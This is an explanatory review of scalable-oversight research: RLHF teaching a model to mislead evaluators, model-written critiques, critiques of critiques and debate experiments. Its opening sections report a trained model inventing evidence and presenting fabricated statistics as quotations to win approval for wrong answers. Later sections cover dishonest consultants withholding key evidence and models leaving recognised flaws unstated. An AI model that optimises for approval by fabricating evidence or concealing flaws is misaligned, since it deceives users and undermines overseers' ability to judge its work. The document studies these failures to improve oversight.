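Preference training rewards whatever people approve of. If people can't properly check an answer, a model can win more approval by becoming more convincing without becoming more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody is trying to train a misleading model.

The researchers used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A seven-billion-parameter model chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers then used PPO to train the model against a reward model. One version of the reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another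 on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies.

The team hired 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator saw the text, the model's answer and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The table shows the results in percent.

| Source of the reward model's training data | Evaluators' errors, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
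|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |

Approval rose by 6.0 points with the reward model based on similar arguments and by 9.4 with the one based on Chatbot Arena, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5 percent was worse than chance. They had not become less careful, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it got more questions right and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than PPO.

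Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one option and ending with the other. After training, they were consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up economic statistics and presented them as quotations, which led an evaluator to accept the wrong answer. Training also made errors in computer programs harder for evaluators to catch. Given ten minutes and the ability to run their own tests, evaluators accepted 30 percent of the wrong programs before training and 48 percent after.

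At the speed OpenAI measured for its labellers, an evaluator could read only about 720 of the 5,000 tokens in three minutes. The study therefore doesn't show that people who had read the whole text would be fooled as often. Labellers in the book project could read all of their input, which protected them from this problem within each task. But someone choosing between two summaries of a novel they hadn't read would be worse off than the study's evaluators, who could at least look things up.

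### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave labellers lists of possible flaws in summaries. The OpenAI team included researchers from the book project. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the model wrote that a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game. A single model learned from human demonstrations both to write the summaries and to criticise them.

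In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in summaries of passages 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. Some also saw up to eight critiques written by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw.

Labellers who were given critiques found about 50 percent more flaws and took only a little longer. They criticised 78 percent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 percent without critiques, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

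These figures could also rise if labellers accepted bad criticisms, so the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to review the results. Labellers had found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without. The share of valid criticisms was almost the same, at 71 and 73 percent. The critiques helped, but labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

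Most of the model's critiques were about missing information, and they helped people find only modestly more inaccuracies. The task was also fairly easy, taking people around ten minutes at most. Saunders and colleagues first tried having labellers compare two summaries, but found that harder to work with and switched to having them list flaws. The experiment therefore shows that critiques help people notice flaws, but not that a policy trained on those people's judgements would improve, because a reward model learns from comparisons.

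### Flaws a model recognises but doesn't state

A critic is less useful if it can tell that a summary is bad but can't say why. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by having the model write two summaries and choosing between them in two ways:

- By recognition, which picks the summary that the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- By critique, which has the model criticise both summaries and picks the one with the less serious flaws, according to people who check the critiques.

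Selecting summaries by the flaws the model recognised gave better results than selecting them by its written critiques, which suggests that the model could not state every flaw it recognised. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise, but the gap between the two methods did not shrink. Critiques did better than recognition on two simpler tasks, adding numbers and answering school reading questions.

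The gap may arise because the model knows about specific flaws and leaves them out. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might instead recognise the writing style of a labeller who tends to make mistakes, without knowing what is wrong in a particular summary. Either way, a low score without a reason gives the labeller judging the summary nothing to check.

### Critics in training, and critiques of critiques

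Later work has used critics to produce rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge sees a problem, a proposed answer, and a critic's argument, and the judge's verdict serves as the reward label. The paper reports that this helps judges assess models stronger than themselves. It also cites experiments by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games, in which every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

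A critic trained to persuade a judge could learn to invent flaws, just as the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to invent evidence, so somebody has to check the critic too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes further rounds of criticism, on the theory that criticising a critique is easier than writing the original critique. Experiments with people, with models, and with people judging models' critiques supported the theory.

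Suppose a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* reports a marriage proposal when the scene is really an invitation to dance. Someone has to notice the mistake to criticise it, but a person checking that criticism only has to read the lines it cites. If nobody notices the mistake, more rounds won't help, because they only cover points that a critique has already raised.

### Debate about an unread story

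In a debate, two experts defend different answers, and each tries to convince a judge who knows less. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate should favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Ought's 2019 experiments had a similar design, with a judge questioning two experts about a review, but Ought could not show that the method worked reliably.

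The first tests of debate on QuALITY also found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for a correct and an incorrect answer and chose supporting excerpts. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds with the story. The excerpts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments, allowed five minutes, and found much the same result.

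Two later studies found that debate helped. Both compared it with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues recruited people from New York University, mainly members of its debate team, and also tested GPT-4 as a debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument.

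| Study and debaters | What judges could read | Accuracy with debate (%) | Accuracy in the comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, writers with counter-arguments | Story for up to five minutes, plus excerpts | 72 | 75 with excerpts only |
| Michael and colleagues, people | Quotations only | 84 | 74 with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78 | 80 with consultancy |
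| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 88 | 78 with consultancy, 60 with no help |

The studies compared debate with different baselines. In the 2022 studies, judges who saw no arguments still had excerpts chosen by both sides and could look at the story. In Khan and colleagues' study, the unaided judges had only the question and two answers, so the rise in accuracy from 60 to 88 percent includes everything that judges learned from the quotations.

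The quotations may account for much of the gain. In a separate test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues found that arguments without quotations lowered accuracy, while quotations without arguments gave better results than both together. This fits the 2022 finding that excerpts helped and arguments did not. None of the four main experiments gave human judges only the quotations while hiding the rest of the story. A pilot for the two-turn study did, but it was used to choose judges and set time limits. It is therefore unclear how much the arguments helped human judges beyond what the quotations did.

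The later debaters also exchanged several rounds of arguments, whereas the writers in the single-turn study did not respond to each other. The debaters' skill probably mattered too, since Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 used little evidence and often repeated quotations. The judges in the later studies also had more practice. Letting judges ask questions is unlikely to explain the better results, since it made no difference in Khan and colleagues' study. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to say which change mattered most.

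### Why an opponent helps

A consultant can mislead a judge by leaving out evidence. Michael and colleagues reviewed the consultancies in which judges chose wrongly and found that in 52 percent of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A labeller high in the book tree has the same problem when the lower summaries omit something, though the omission is unintentional. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply the missing evidence, but in 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence.

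Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, confirmed the result for debate by training an eight-billion-parameter model to win debates against itself. The accuracy of a GPT-4 Turbo judge rose by four percentage points, although nobody told the debating model which answers were correct. Training a consultant to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain.

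Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. At least for this judge, most of debate's advantage over consultancy seems to come from hearing both sides, and replying to an opponent may matter less.

The benefit of debate also depends on the judge lacking information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Compared with judges who answered alone, debate helped when the judges could not see the text, but results were mixed on other tasks. A labeller who has not read the book also lacks the text, which is the condition in which debate worked best.

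Some newer evidence comes from outside fiction. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and debate raised their accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. Their accuracy on related topics rose less, from 51 to 58 percent, which could easily be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which two models that disagree work together to find the right answer, rather than each defending a fixed side. Its tests use only questions on which the models already disagreed, which is closer to how two readers might differ over a novel.

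### Finding what the lower summaries conceal

The table compares how these aids would work for someone judging a book summary.

| Aid | What the judge sees | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-level summaries | A short account of the whole text | Events that the new summary leaves out or contradicts | Mistakes and omissions in the lower summaries |
| Critiques | A list of possible flaws | Flaws the critic can state and the judge can check | Flaws the critic misses or cannot explain |
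| Critiques of critiques | Objections to the listed flaws | Invented or trivial complaints | Flaws that nobody has raised |
| Debate | Arguments for both sides, with quotations | False claims that a short quotation can refute | Errors that both sides accept, and facts too scattered to quote |

A critic or debater who had read the whole chapter could expose the false marriage proposal by quoting the lines about dancing. But labellers judge a summary only against its direct input, and that rule would have to change for them to use the quotation. The program would also have to check that the quotation was real. Khan and colleagues did this automatically, and warn that without verified evidence a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

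Both FABLES and Ought's experiments showed that short quotations are not always enough to settle a claim. The QuALITY stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and a 120,000-token novel is about 17 times as long. In a novel, evidence about a character's growing resentment could be spread over hundreds of pages.

A book summary also makes many claims, while a debate usually settles only one question. A debate in Khan and colleagues' study had at most 900 words, which would take about five minutes to read at the speed of OpenAI's labellers. Reading one for each of the roughly 24 claims in a FABLES summary would take a labeller about two hours. That is much less than the eight hours needed to read the book, but far more than the few minutes needed for a top task in the tree.

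Debate would be quicker if each debater defended one of two competing summaries and argued only about the differences. However, both summaries may repeat the same false proposal, because the same policy wrote them from the same lower-level summaries. Neither debater would then gain by mentioning it. A critic that isn't defending either summary would be better suited to finding this kind of error.

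### Help with coherence

Of these aids, critiques are the most promising for improving coherence. A labeller can notice an unexplained character without having read the book, and Chang and colleagues showed that GPT-4 can find such problems too, but fixing them requires knowing the book. A critic that had read *A History of Burning* could explain who the woman by the lake is, and the model could add this to its summary.

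Saunders and colleagues tested revision on their shorter texts. Large models improved their summaries when they received the most helpful of several critiques. But they did about as well, and possibly better, by writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the one the model rated best. The researchers did not test whether critiques could turn a list of events into a connected story.

The debate experiments measured only whether judges chose the right answer, so they provide no evidence about coherence. Debate might make summaries less coherent if it rewarded claims that are easy to defend with a quotation, such as that someone left town, over claims that are harder to support, such as an account of how a marriage slowly failed.

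Nobody appears to have compared lower-level summaries, critiques and debate as aids for judging the same book summaries. Wu and colleagues tried only lower-level summaries, and Saunders and colleagues note that they compared critiques only with no assistance. A direct test would have labellers use each aid to choose between the same pairs of summaries, and would compare their choices with those of people who had read the books.
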